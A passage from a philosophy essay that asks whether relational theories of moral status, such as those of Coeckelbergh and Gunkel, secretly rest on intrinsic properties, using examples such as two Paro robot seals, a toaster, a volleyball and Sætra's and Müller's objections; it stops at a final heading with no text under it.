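# Do Relational Theories of Moral Status Secretly Rely on Intrinsic Properties?

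## What moral status is, and two ways of explaining it

To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake. Kicking a dog is wrong, and most people think it wrongs the dog, whereas kicking in a car door wrongs the car's owner and not the car. So dogs have moral status and cars don't, but moral philosophers disagree about why. The usual explanation is something about the dog itself, such as its ability to feel pain. Relational theories instead explain the dog's status by its connections with others: who lives with it, who responds to it, and what part it has in a shared life. Critics suspect that these theories restate the usual explanation in different terms. Much of the argument has concerned robots, because the two explanations seem to lead to different conclusions about them. People grow attached to machines that, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.

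### The terms of the dispute

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status (or "moral standing") when there are moral reasons, for that entity's own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. An animal has moral status if there is at least some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Kant objected to cruelty to animals on the grounds that it might lead us to mistreat people. That may be a good reason to be kind to a dog, but it is a reason about people, and if it were the only one, the dog would have no moral status. Relational theorists have to keep the same distinction in mind. If a nurse keeps a patient's robot out of the bin because the patient loves it, the nurse acts for the patient's sake, which doesn't yet show that the robot has moral status.

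The reasons that make up moral status are also impartial, meaning that they hold for every moral agent. A father has two reasons not to kill his child: he is the child's father, and the child has moral status. A stranger has only the second reason, which applies equally to both of them. Many philosophers add that moral status comes in degrees, the highest being "full moral status", which carries a very strong presumption against killing or otherwise interfering with whoever has it. The dispute over relations is sometimes about full moral status and sometimes about having any moral status at all.

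A moral patient is an entity that has moral status, and a moral agent is one that can have duties and be responsible for its actions. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent, while most adults are both. A patient need not be able to return the consideration we owe it.

An intrinsic property is a feature that a thing has in itself, without essential reference to anything else. A relational property, which some writers call extrinsic, is a feature that a thing has only through some connection to another thing. For example, a wedding ring may have the intrinsic property of being made of gold and the relational property of having belonged to somebody's grandmother. If a jeweller copied the ring atom for atom, the copy would also be gold, but it would not have belonged to the grandmother. Among living things, the standard example of an intrinsic property is the ability to feel pain, and that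 of a relational property is being cared for. A cat whose owner dies can still feel pain, even if nobody cares for it any more.

Some properties are harder to classify. People often cite being human as if it were simply a fact about the individual, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts species membership as relational because it consists in belonging to a kind. Capacities that nobody can exercise alone, such as the capacity to respond to another who responds in turn, are also difficult. A castaway still has this capacity, but it is not obvious whether it is intrinsic or relational, and at least one relational theory depends on the answer.

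### The properties approach

The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls the usual explanation the properties approach, and he reduces it to an argument of three lines. In the version that Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Entity *x* has property *p*.
2. Whatever has property *p* has moral status *s*.
3. So *x* has moral status *s*.

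If *p* is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, the argument is: a hen is sentient; whatever is sentient has moral status; so the hen has moral status. Biologists can help assess the first premise, which is a claim about hens, but biology can't settle the second, which is a moral claim. The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

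On the properties approach, *p* is the *ground* of moral status, meaning that it makes the hen matter. The ground is different from whatever leads us to think she matters. A farmer might realize that a hen is in pain only because she squawks, but on this approach she would matter just as much if she suffered in silence. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

Philosophers who accept the three lines can still disagree about what *p* is. Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, chooses the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan chooses being "the subject of a life", which roughly means having wants, memories and a welfare that matters to oneself. Kant chose autonomy, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning. In animal ethics the approach is often called moral individualism, because it bases moral status on an individual's own characteristics and not on the groups to which the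 individual belongs.

This approach has a good record. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that Western societies reasoned this way when they extended moral status to slaves, women and, partly, some animals. Once somebody showed that the excluded could talk or suffer, there was no longer an excuse for excluding them. But the choice of *p* has long caused trouble. If *p* is a sophisticated capacity such as autonomy, infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack it. If *p* is something as simple as sentience, infants qualify, but so do most animals, apparently on equal terms, which many people find equally hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing account has fully met this difficulty. Its companion entry, *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, identifies accounts based on individual attributes as the main source of the claim that some human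 beings lack full moral status, and lists giving up such accounts among the possible responses. So philosophers had a reason unrelated to robots to look for an alternative.

### Coeckelbergh's case against it

Coeckelbergh begins by objecting to the first premise, asking how we know that *x* really has *p*. Nobody can observe consciousness or the capacity to suffer directly. We infer them from behaviour and anatomy, and people contest the inferences. A sceptic will say we can never be certain about the inner states of anything but ourselves.

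This argument against the properties approach is weaker than it looks. Our uncertainty about whether a lobster feels pain does not show that its moral status depends on something other than pain. It may only show that we cannot be sure of its moral status, which many people who worry about lobsters already believe. The properties approach also does not require certainty. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh 2025) cites Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* as an example of the approach applied to AI, and describes Sebo as thinking that a high probability of sentience can be enough. Coeckelbergh concedes part of the point. He accepts the philosopher Steve Torrance's remark that the demand for certainty belongs to the Cartesian tradition Coeckelbergh wants to leave behind. His considered position is that we already know other entities through living with them, in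 a practical and mostly unspoken way, before any question about their inner states comes up. He may be right, and a nursing-home resident who has spent a year with a robot does know a great deal about life with it. But it is harder to see how this would tell her whether the robot feels anything, which a defender of the properties approach will say is what we wanted to know.

Coeckelbergh also questions the second premise. Even if we knew that a robot was conscious, we would still need to know that consciousness confers moral status, and we have no "Book of Values", as he puts it, in which to look this up. The long disagreement between Singer and Regan lends this objection some support, as does the difficulty over infants and animals. But the objection applies to moral knowledge in general. Someone who says that being loved or being part of a community confers moral status has no Book of Values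 either. Coeckelbergh recognizes this, and it shapes the theory he goes on to propose.

His remaining objection, the most distinctive of the three, is about behaviour. Pleo is a toy robot dinosaur, and Paro is a care robot that looks like a baby seal and is used mainly by elderly people. People who live with these robots stroke them, talk to them as they would to babies or pets, and take care that they do not fall, though they usually know perfectly well that the robots are machines. On the properties approach, we can only treat this gap between belief and behaviour as the owner's mistake: "Don't you know this is a machine?" Coeckelbergh finds this response unhelpful because it dismisses the owners' experience as childish or ignorant without trying to understand it. Even a proof that Paro has no moral status would not change that experience.

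A defender of the properties approach can agree that people's behaviour towards Paro is interesting, explain it by the human habit of seeing minds everywhere, and still hold that Paro has no moral status. The fact that people stroke and cuddle Paro doesn't rule this out. The objection has force only if the role an entity plays in people's lives helps determine what they owe it, which is the claim relational theories defend.

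### Relational alternatives

The relational approach is a family of views that differ considerably over which relations matter. An entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2016) describes the approach broadly as the view that beneficent ties, or other bonds of sharing, constitute moral status, right action or good character. The entry distinguishes this approach from ethics centred on the individual and from ethics centred on wholes.

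Coeckelbergh arrives at his version in two steps. First, he proposes that moral status emerges through relations between entities. An animal has a place in an ecosystem and in a web of social ties, and a history attached to particular places and habits, so to define its moral status apart from these is to talk about an abstraction. But a theory that merely replaced "properties" with "relations" would need its own Book of Values, so he then turns to the relation between the person who ascribes moral status and the entity that receives it. He says that what matters morally is how the entity appears to us, which is never a private matter. Whether someone meets a robot as an "it" or a "he", a machine or a companion, depends on the language available, the technology, religion, and how people in that society already live with machines. Borrowing a term from Wittgenstein, he calls all of this a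 "form of life", and he thinks moral status grows within it slowly and only partly under our control. He does not conclude that robots have moral status, and he personally doubts that relations with robots will ever make the full ethical relation possible. He insists that some ways of seeing an entity are better than others, but denies that we can use a theory of properties to determine in advance which these are.

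David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology and Coeckelbergh's frequent co-author, starts from Emmanuel Levinas, the twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what there is. Levinas thought that when I really encounter another person, their "face" makes a claim on me, and I am answerable to them before I have established anything about what sort of being they are. On the ordinary picture, we find out what a thing is first and then work out how to treat it. But someone who hears a cry from a ditch at night and stops the car has not first gone through the three lines above. Levinas reserved this relation for human beings. Gunkel questions this limit and proposes leaving the category of the "other" open to animals and machines. As he and Coeckelbergh describe his more recent work, he also holds that the moral and legal standing of robots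 should depend on the roles they occupy in human society. Together, the two draw the stronger conclusion that the properties we cite are products of our relations with others, not the source of those relations.

Care ethics came to focus on relations in a different way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings first among its major authors and explains that it began with private and intimate life, then spread to politics, animals and the environment. Its basic unit is a pair, the one who cares and the one who receives care. Virtually all care theorists treat the relation as more fundamental than the individual, according to *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, which quotes Virginia Held's remark that for many of them persons are "at least partly constituted by their social ties". Care ethics is mostly a theory of how to act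 well towards those we have ties to, and it bears on moral status only indirectly. Eva Kittay is an exception. She holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, which includes every infant and every person with a cognitive disability, whatever their abilities.

Kittay's view faces an objection from impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, on theories of this type, a special relationship gives reasons only to those inside it. If a human infant's protection comes from its ties to other humans, a visiting Martian would have no reason not to kill it. The objection is strong against theories that require the relation to hold between the infant and the person deciding what to do. It is less clear that the objection defeats Kittay's view, since a Martian could also recognise and respect the fact that the infant is someone's child, though she would still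 have to explain why the Martian should care.

Another view is Thaddeus Metz's modal relationalism, on which a being's moral status depends on its capacity for communal relationships, whether or not it has any.

Critics of all these views raise an objection that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh discuss under the heading of "residual properties". People cuddle Paro but not a toaster because Paro looks and moves like a baby seal, so the relation seems to depend on what the thing is like. If so, relationalism still rests on the intrinsic properties it set out to replace. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote Henrik Skaug Sætra, who calls it "in reality a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach".

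## The argument that relations depend on properties

Sætra's remark about camouflage is the conclusion of a short argument. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, does not number the steps, but they come to this:

1. An entity's moral status depends on how we relate to it.
2. How we relate to an entity depends on its properties.
3. So an entity's moral status depends on its properties.

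Relationalists are committed to the first premise, and the second looks like common sense. Suppose a care home bought two Paro seals from the same batch. One has been a resident's companion for five years. She has named it, talks to it in the mornings, and worries about who will have it when she dies. The other has never left its box. A relationalist might say that the companion seal matters because of what it has become in the resident's life. But it became her companion because it has soft fur, turns its head when she speaks and makes small noises when she strokes it. So these features of the seal seem to be why it matters.

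Sætra supports the argument by observing that people who claim to ignore species and judge a being's moral status only by how they relate to it will often give that status to exactly the entities that already had it. This is because the beings they relate to in the right way will mostly have human-like properties. Robots seem to be the exception, but Sætra explains that engineers now design social robots with the very properties that encourage people to form relations with them, such as Paro's fur. In Sætra's view, this is why relationalism has become so prominent in the debate about robots.

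His premise is at first that the properties of others determine how we relate to them. He then cites Josh Gellers, whom he counts among the relationalists, as acknowledging the weaker claim that properties at least significantly influence our relations. The weaker claim is surely true, but the stronger one is doubtful. The home might have given identical seals to two residents, one of whom adored hers while the other left it on top of the wardrobe. The difference would lie in the residents or their circumstances, such as whether a nurse happened to bring the seal in on a lonely afternoon.

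Sætra also distinguishes between the properties an entity actually has and those we perceive it to have, and he thinks relationalism takes two forms depending on which of these matter. If moral status requires the actual capacities for a mutual relationship, even the most sophisticated lifelike robots don't qualify. The seal, for instance, doesn't care about the resident who cares about it. If perceived properties are enough, the seal may qualify, but so may anything else that people treat as though it had a mind, such as the volleyball in one of Sætra's examples.

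The charge that relationalism secretly relies on intrinsic properties fits only theories based on actual rather than perceived properties. The capacity to care about somebody looks like a feature of an individual, so a theory that rests on it is at least close to the properties approach. But nothing can seem affectionate unless it seems so to somebody, so a theorist who bases moral status on perceived properties has given up the claim that it depends on intrinsic ones. And if relationalism really gives moral status to a volleyball, it can't just be the properties approach in disguise, because that approach gives a volleyball none. It would be fairer to read Sætra as posing a dilemma for relationalists, who must choose between a theory that excludes robots and one that includes far too much.

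### Nyholm's milder version

The philosopher Sven Nyholm made a more modest claim in a 2020 book. In the passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, he grants that Gunkel is probably right that we don't usually establish what somebody is like before deciding what consideration they deserve. But he thinks that properties, especially mental ones, still help determine what kind of treatment is appropriate.

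A nurse who sits down beside a frightened patient and takes his hand doesn't first establish that he is capable of fear. But if she then discovers that the "patient" is a training mannequin, she has no reason to go on holding its hand. She responded before thinking about properties, but her response was still open to correction by a fact about what was in the bed.

This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the relationalists' reasoning, because the order in which thoughts occur to us does not settle what justifies our treatment of anyone. Sætra's argument has a similar gap, since what leads us to form relations doesn't settle what justifies our treatment either.

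Relationalists can accept much of what Nyholm says. How we should look after a cat depends on what cats eat, and how we should look after Paro depends on how its battery charges. Properties would then shape *what* we owe an entity but leave open *why* we owe it anything. Nyholm's emphasis on mental properties is harder for them to accept. If a thing has no mental life, it is unclear what it would mean to treat it well for its own sake, as opposed to keeping it in good condition.

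Nyholm's own position on robots reflects this. According to the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* review *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism* (2022), he thinks we should show some moral restraint towards robots that look or behave like humans or animals, out of respect for beings that have moral status. This reason concerns people and animals, like Kant's reason for being kind to dogs, so it doesn't give the robot moral status. It also seems to apply equally to both seals, because they look the same.

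### Causing, enabling and grounding

Sætra's argument uses the word "depends" in every line, and its conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing throughout. It can mean at least three things. Properties might *cause* a relation by leading somebody to form it, *enable* it by making it possible, or *ground* moral status by being what makes the entity matter. Sætra needs to conclude that properties ground moral status, since that is what the properties approach holds, but his evidence is about what causes relations, and perhaps about what makes certain relations possible.

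A property can help explain why a relation exists without being the source of the duty that the relation creates. Suppose Tom promises his neighbour Rosa that he will water her tomatoes while she is away. He offers because she is funny and he likes her, and he would not have offered to a neighbour who bored him. Rosa can also understand the offer, and on most accounts there would have been no promise if she couldn't. But Tom has a duty to water the tomatoes because he promised, not because Rosa is funny or can understand him.

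By Sætra's reasoning, Tom's duty depends on Rosa's sense of humour, because the duty depends on the promise and the promise depended on her humour. This is true in the sense that Tom would never have made the promise to a dull neighbour. But her humour led to the duty without being its basis, since Tom would still have to water the tomatoes if Rosa phoned halfway through her holiday in a foul, humourless mood.

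Her ability to understand Tom, unlike her humour, was necessary for the promise. But Tom has a second neighbour, to whom he has promised nothing, who is just as funny and just as able to understand a promise, and he has no such duty to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) notes that we owe a promissory duty only to those we made the promise to, whereas we owe the duty not to harm to everyone. Both neighbours have the relevant abilities, so these can't account for the difference in Tom's duties to them.

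Philosophers disagree about which "uptake" conditions a promisee must be able to meet. The usual ones include being aware of the promise, accepting it, and expecting or relying on its fulfilment. Small children can't do all of this, yet a promise to a small child seems binding. Albrecht suggests that when parents promise their young child a good education, they also accept the promise on the child's behalf, as they might accept a gift of money. If so, someone other than the promisee can meet the acceptance condition. But this dispute is about what a promise needs in order to succeed, and people on either side can agree that the parents' duty comes from having promised, not from the child's ability to understand.

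Jonathan Dancy explains this difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, using the example of a promise extracted by threats, which gives the promisor no reason to keep it. Dancy thinks that when I promise freely, the fact that I promised counts in favour of doing what I said. The fact that nobody forced me is an enabling condition, which means that my promise would not have been a reason without it. It doesn't itself count in favour of keeping the promise, and combining it with the promise doesn't create a further reason.

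The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) also illustrates this idea with a joke. The fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it. If the remark would also be offensive, this might defeat the reason altogether, and if everyone in the room is unduly gloomy, the reason may be stronger than usual. When there is a reason to make the remark, it is that the remark is funny. The other facts enable, defeat or strengthen that reason.

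Relationalists can say the same about the companion seal. The resident took to it because of its fur and responsiveness, and perhaps nothing without some such features could have become her companion. It doesn't follow that the seal matters because of these features, any more than it follows that Tom owes Rosa something because she is funny.

Sætra's observation about who ends up with moral status does not fill this gap in the argument either. Suppose that relational theories and the properties approach did give moral status to exactly the same beings. The relevant relations and properties would then go together, but this would not show which of them gives a being its moral status. Similarly, every student with a library card might also have a student number, but only the card lets her borrow a book. One kind of fact *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ without some difference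 in the second. According to *Particularism and Supervenience*, Dancy argues that supervenience cannot capture the idea that some features of a thing *make* it have its moral properties.

### What the critic can still say

One version of Sætra's argument avoids the equivocation. If intrinsic properties grounded the relation, and the relation grounded moral status, it would be natural to conclude that the properties ultimately grounded moral status. Some relations do rest on intrinsic properties in this way. Anna is taller than Ben because of her height and his, and those two heights fully determine who is taller.

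Whether one person is taller than another depends only on their heights, but being somebody's companion for five years depends on a shared history. However fully we described the resident and the boxed seal as they are today, nothing in the seal's own features would make it her companion. Even if the bond depends partly on intrinsic properties, some of these belong to the resident, such as her memory, her patience and her fondness for animals. On the properties approach, an entity's moral status rests on its own properties, not those of the people around it.

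A critic might also reject Dancy's distinction between reasons and enabling conditions. The Stanford entry on particularism and generalism lists several philosophers, among them Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz, who would include enabling conditions in a larger, "whole" reason. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, applies this to promises. Tom's reason is that he *freely* promised, not merely that he promised. This proposal rests on the principle, accepted by many writers on grounding, that a full ground guarantees whatever it grounds. A promise does not guarantee a duty, because someone might have made it under threat, so on this principle the promise can be only part of the full ground.

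One of Dancy's several replies is that if we keep adding conditions, we may never stop, and will end up with a reason too complicated to help anyone decide what to do. The handout responds that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's examples. That seems fair, but the dispute about whole reasons remains open.

We don't have to settle this question to assess the charge against relationalism. Suppose the critic is right, and the companion seal matters because it is both a person's long-standing companion and responsive in certain ways. Properties would then be part of the ground of its moral status, and a relationalist who had said that only relations count would have to withdraw that claim. But the companionship would also be part of the ground. A theory that grounds moral status in a relation together with some properties is a mixed theory rather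 than the properties approach in disguise, and defenders of the properties approach probably wouldn't be happy to accept it as their own.

The comparison with promising is also limited, because Rosa already had moral status before Tom promised her anything. The promise only added a particular duty to her. Nobody can acquire a duty to a toaster by promising it something. A critic could reasonably say that relations always work like this, creating special duties to those who already have moral status but never giving anything that status. The example of Tom and Rosa gives no reason to reject this view. It shows that Sætra's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, but the conclusion could still be true.

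For the same reason, the distinction between grounds and enabling conditions doesn't favour relationalists in particular. A defender of the properties approach might say that sentience grounds moral status and that living alongside animals merely enables us to notice it.

### Two seals, one of them in a box

Before using the seals to test the argument, we need to set aside a reading on which Sætra's conclusion is trivial. In ordinary philosophical usage, being the resident's companion is a property of the seal in her room. So is being two corridors away from the kitchen. If "properties" includes properties like these, every relational theory is a theory on which moral status depends on properties, and we can even fit it into the three-line argument that Coeckelbergh criticizes:

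1. This seal has the property of being somebody's long-standing companion.
2. Whatever has that property has moral status.
3. So this seal has moral status.

This is no objection to relationalists, since it restates their own view. The charge that relational theories secretly rely on properties has force only if "properties" means intrinsic properties.

The standard test for intrinsic properties is that perfect duplicates share all of them, as the wedding ring and its copy illustrate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* quotes this test from the philosopher David Lewis. The two seals are already nearly duplicates, but after five years the companion's fur will have worn thin where the resident strokes it. Suppose a technician copies every worn patch, and everything stored in the companion's electronics, onto the seal in the cupboard. The two seals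 now share all their intrinsic properties.

If intrinsic properties fix moral status, the two seals must have the same status. A relationalist can say instead that the companion has some moral status and the copy has none. If she is right, intrinsic properties do not fix moral status, because the seals have the same intrinsic properties.

A defender of the properties approach will reply that she isn't right, since neither seal feels anything and so neither has moral status. Many readers will agree. But Sætra's objection was that relationalism is *the same theory* under another name, and a single theory could not imply opposite answers about the same seal. The example therefore shows that the two theories differ, even if relationalism is false.

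The example also distinguishes relationalism from John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", which Sætra mentions in the same discussion. On that view, our duties to others rest on their observable behaviour and not on anything hidden inside them. If the copy were switched on, it would behave exactly as the companion does, so an ethical behaviourist who thought that the companion's behaviour gave us duties towards it would have to say the same about the copy. A relationalist who uses the example therefore has to cite the five years when asked why the companion matters. If she can only point to what it does, Sætra would have good grounds to suspect that she isn't really a relationalist.

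She must also be appealing to the actual five years. If she says that any seal matters because people *could* bond with it, then both seals qualify and, as Sætra points out, she is again relying on something all Paros have in common.

The relationalist can treat the seals differently without abandoning the rule that we should treat like cases alike. As Delon (2015) explains in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism*, the rule requires some relevant difference between two things that differ morally, but that difference need not be intrinsic. If a certain relation is relevant, then two things that are alike in themselves but differ in moral status must differ in that relation, as the seals do. Someone could still object that a history of companionship is not relevant, but she would need a reason beyond consistency.

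### Whether the seal can matter for its own sake

So far, the relationalist's view about the companion seal has only been granted without argument. A nurse who keeps the companion seal out of the bin, but doesn't mind what happens to the seal in the cupboard, may be acting purely for the resident's sake.

The relationalist might answer that some things are valuable in themselves because of their history. Delon (2014), in *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, collects several examples from other philosophers, including the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen from the same box would write just as well, but we value Lincoln's pen for its own sake and not just as a tool. Philosophers call this *final* value, and the pen has it because of its history, which is extrinsic. The companion seal might have the same sort of final value.

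Delon argues from final value that moral status can depend on extrinsic properties too. Anything with moral status has final value, and its status depends on the same properties as that value. Some things with moral status have final value that comes from extrinsic properties, so their status depends partly on those properties. The argument relies mainly on the claim that status and value depend on the same properties, which a critic could reject. She might say that a pet dog's history with a family gives it extra value without adding to its moral status, which comes from its capacity to suffer.

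Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the seal has moral status. Delon holds that a thing can have moral status only if it has a welfare, meaning that its life can go better or worse. We ought not to snap Lincoln's pen, but we wouldn't wrong the pen by snapping it. On this view both seals lack moral status, and the companion seal is at most a precious object.

Delon thinks vulnerability is an extrinsic property that does ground moral status in beings that can suffer. Vulnerability depends on a being's surroundings, whereas a vase is fragile because of what it is made of, and a perfect duplicate would be fragile anywhere. Two duplicate dogs would be equally capable of suffering, but one locked in a flat, where its owner controls its food and water, would be far more vulnerable than one living where it can find both for itself. Delon thinks we owe vulnerable beings protection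 for their own sake, and that this gives everyone, not just their owners, a reason to protect them.

A defender of the properties approach can reply that the two dogs may have equal moral status and simply need different things, just as doctors spend more time on sick patients without thinking that they matter more. Delon, however, holds that a being's moral status just consists in what we owe it, so if we owe the dogs different things, their status differs to that extent. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the phrase "moral status". But the example of the dogs still shows that a being's surroundings can affect what we owe it for its own sake, which the example of the seals could not show.

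### Bell on reasons that bind everyone

People who hear the story of the two seals often feel that the relation must get its importance from something else. They may be assuming that only intrinsic properties can ground moral status. Anyone who accepts this assumption will naturally think that a relational theory is either false or secretly about intrinsic properties. Delon calls the assumption "intrinsicalism" and complains that its defenders usually use it against relational views without arguing for it.

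There is, however, an argument for it, which concerns the kind of reason that moral status gives us. Philosophers call impartial reasons of this kind agent-neutral. They contrast them with agent-relative reasons, which hold only for particular people, such as the special reason that, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics*, you have to further your own daughter's interests. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, a leading defender of moral individualism, holds that relations supply only agent-relative ones. The argument would then go like this:

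1. Whatever grounds moral status gives rise to agent-neutral reasons.
2. Only intrinsic properties give rise to agent-neutral reasons.
3. So only intrinsic properties ground moral status.

In *Against Moral Individualism* (2023), Elizabeth Bell rejects the claim that only intrinsic properties give rise to agent-neutral reasons. She examines the two main ways philosophers distinguish agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons, and argues that neither rules out agent-neutral reasons based on morally important relational properties. She concludes that moral individualist accounts of moral status are false.

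The line is hard to draw where moral individualists want it. A common test is whether a reason, stated in full, refers back to the person who has it. "She is *my* daughter" does, and only her parents can say it truly. "She is *somebody's* daughter" does not, and anyone can take it into account, even though being somebody's daughter is clearly a relational property. Similarly, only the resident can truly say of the seal, "it is my companion", but a new cleaner can understand that it is the companion of the woman in that room and treat that as a reason not to throw it out.

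Delon reaches a similar result by considering what parents need. Their special duty to look after their children is agent-relative, but they can't fulfil it without schools, health care and a good deal of tolerance from other people. So everyone else has an agent-neutral reason to let them fulfil it and to help them. Delon adds that we owe this to the children as well as to their parents.

Bell's argument also affects the debate about animals. Many defenders of animals base the so-called argument from marginal cases on the difficulty over infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. According to this argument, if these humans have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals, we can't justify treating them so much better. An obvious reply is that these humans stand in special relations to the rest of us. Defenders of the argument have tended to answer that special relations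 cannot ground moral status. If Bell is right, that answer is not enough, and they have to show what is wrong with the particular relation in question.

Her conclusion that moral individualism is *false* seems to need a further step. A reason can apply to everybody without being a reason to act for the sake of the thing it concerns. Everybody has a reason not to snap Lincoln's pen, and the cleaner's reason to spare the seal might be entirely for the resident's benefit. So a moral individualist could give up the claim about agent-neutral reasons and still maintain, on other grounds, that only intrinsic properties make a thing matter for its own sake. But the individualist would lose the usual argument for that view, which is a considerable loss in the dispute with relationalists. Without some such argument, the individualist has no basis for assuming that intrinsic properties must underlie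 every relation that appears to matter.

### The toaster

The resident also has a toaster, which she has owned for as long as the seal and uses every morning. If it broke, she would buy another, and nobody thinks she would owe the old one anything. The difference must depend largely on what the two machines are like, since she has had both for the same time and her character is the same in both cases. Unlike the toaster, the seal turns towards her and responds to her touch.

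A relational theory that ignored properties could not explain why people in care homes bond with robot seals and not with kitchen appliances. But so far properties explain only how one relation formed and why another did not, and this sort of dependence failed to establish Sætra's conclusion. The comparison also can't show what grounds moral status, because the toaster differs from the seal both in its properties and in its relation to the resident. The two seals were a better test because they differed only in their relations.

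A test in the other direction requires a toaster that stands in the same relation to somebody as the seal does to the resident. This is unlikely but possible, since people become attached to all sorts of things. Sætra mentions computers and dolls. Another resident might name her toaster, wish it good morning, take it on visits to her sister and grieve if it broke. If only relations of this kind count, her toaster would have whatever moral status the companion seal has.

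Some relationalists may accept that. Most would probably say that the toaster is different because it never looks at her or responds to anything she does. But they would then be using a feature of the toaster as a reason to deny it moral status despite the attachment, and no longer just explaining how the relation came about. Sætra's objection has real force against this reply. They could respond that talking to a toaster is not the right kind of relation, but they would then have to say what the right kind is without appealing to any feature of the toaster.

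## The problem of saying which relations count

The resident who grieves for her toaster raises a harder question than the two seals did. The toaster has countless relations to other things and people, such as sitting to the left of the kettle, having been packed by a factory worker, and being disliked by its owner's sister. Nobody thinks relations like these give it moral status, so relationalists have to say which relations do. Critics doubt that relationalists can do this without first deciding which features make an entity worth relating to. This objection doesn't rest on Sætra's claim that properties determine how we relate to things, so the distinction between causing and grounding doesn't answer it. Whatever caused a relation, relationalists still have to explain why it counts when others don't.

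### A volleyball and a blanket

Sætra illustrates the problem with two examples, the volleyball in the film *Cast Away* and a child's security blanket. The film's hero, alone on an island for years, names the ball Wilson, argues with it, and weeps when it floats out to sea. Both attachments are sincere, and Sætra asks who is to decide whether they give the ball or the blanket moral status. If there is an objective standard, relationalists have to say what it is and who applies it. If the answer depends on the attached person's own experience, the ball and the blanket may have moral status along with the robots.

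One possible standard is mutuality, which Sætra says is fundamental in care ethics and in relational work on animals. Relationalists about robots leave it out with good reason, since Paro would fail the test along with the blanket. Requiring mutuality would also bring back the question of what the entity is like inside. Metz accepts something close to this and makes the capacity to relate the standard.

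A relationalist could require only responsiveness, which is less than mutuality. The companion seal, unlike the blanket, responds when the resident speaks. The seal in the cupboard could respond too, but only the companion has actually done so, turning towards the resident's voice thousands of times. The relationalist can therefore appeal again to a shared history rather than to a feature of the seal.

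This is a better answer than the critics usually consider, but a child also has a history with her blanket. It warms up when she holds it, takes on her smell, and wears thin where she rubs it. If turning towards a voice counts as an exchange and warming up doesn't, the relationalist needs to say why. The natural explanation is that a creature turns towards a voice when it is paying attention, but as far as anyone can tell, the seal isn't. So either the head-turning counts because it is a sign of a mind, in which case the standard depends on a feature the seal probably lacks, or it counts because we see it as a sign of a mind, in which case the standard again depends on how people see things.

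Coeckelbergh would decide which relations count by how people see things. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, he asks how an entity's features appear to us within a particular relation and the society around it. Almost everyone sees the seal as a small animal and the blanket as a blanket. But the child may see the blanket as a friend, and nobody on the island can overrule the castaway about Wilson. If the majority's view counts for more than the child's, we need a reason for that as well.

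*Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026) criticises the properties approach, relational ethics and ethical behaviourism, and proposes "relational continuity" as the main standard. If continuity mostly means how long a relation lasts, this standard won't exclude the blanket, because some people keep theirs into adulthood.

### If caring is enough

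Suppose the relationalist gives up looking for a standard and says that human attitudes are enough. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reconstructs the resulting argument:

1. If I feel responsibility towards something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility towards robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

Müller then applies the same reasoning to pencils. He likes nice pencils and expects himself and others to treat them with care, so pencils would have moral status, which he considers close to absurd. Requiring that I also *want* to feel responsible when I think it over doesn't help, because a pencil lover might want that too. Replacing "I" with "we" doesn't help either. If we visited a society of pencil-worshippers, we ought to treat their pencils with respect, but we wouldn't have to conclude that pencils have moral status. We also wouldn't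 conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thought so.

Relationalists could fairly object to the first version, since neither Coeckelbergh's social account of appearances nor Gunkel's use of Levinas implies that one man's fondness for pencils is enough to give them moral status. But Müller can quote Gunkel writing about how we *decide* to respond, and the example of the pencil-worshippers doesn't depend on anything private.

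A relationalist could also accept the conclusion. If blankets have some moral status, she mainly gives up an intuition that people in other traditions may not share. She should worry more about beings that nobody cares about. A cat might live on the far side of the castaway's island, where no human has ever seen it, and be slowly dying with its leg caught between two rocks. If moral status comes only from human attitudes, Wilson has it and the cat doesn't.

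She might reply that our attitudes can give moral status but that their absence can't take it away. Müller finds it hard to see how anyone could accept only half of the principle, but one can if moral status has more than one source. Someone who thinks that either being loved or being able to suffer is enough can say that Wilson qualifies because the castaway loves it and the cat qualifies because it can suffer. But this makes sentience part of the theory, a result that some philosophers welcome and others have tried hard to avoid.

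Müller explains cherished objects by what he calls "derived moral status". It would be wrong to step on somebody's teddy bear or the flag of his football club, but only because the owner matters. The blanket and the ball fit this description, and presumably Paro does too. So Müller doesn't need to distinguish Paro from the blanket, unlike someone who thinks Paro matters for its own sake.

### Whether a whole society can be mistaken

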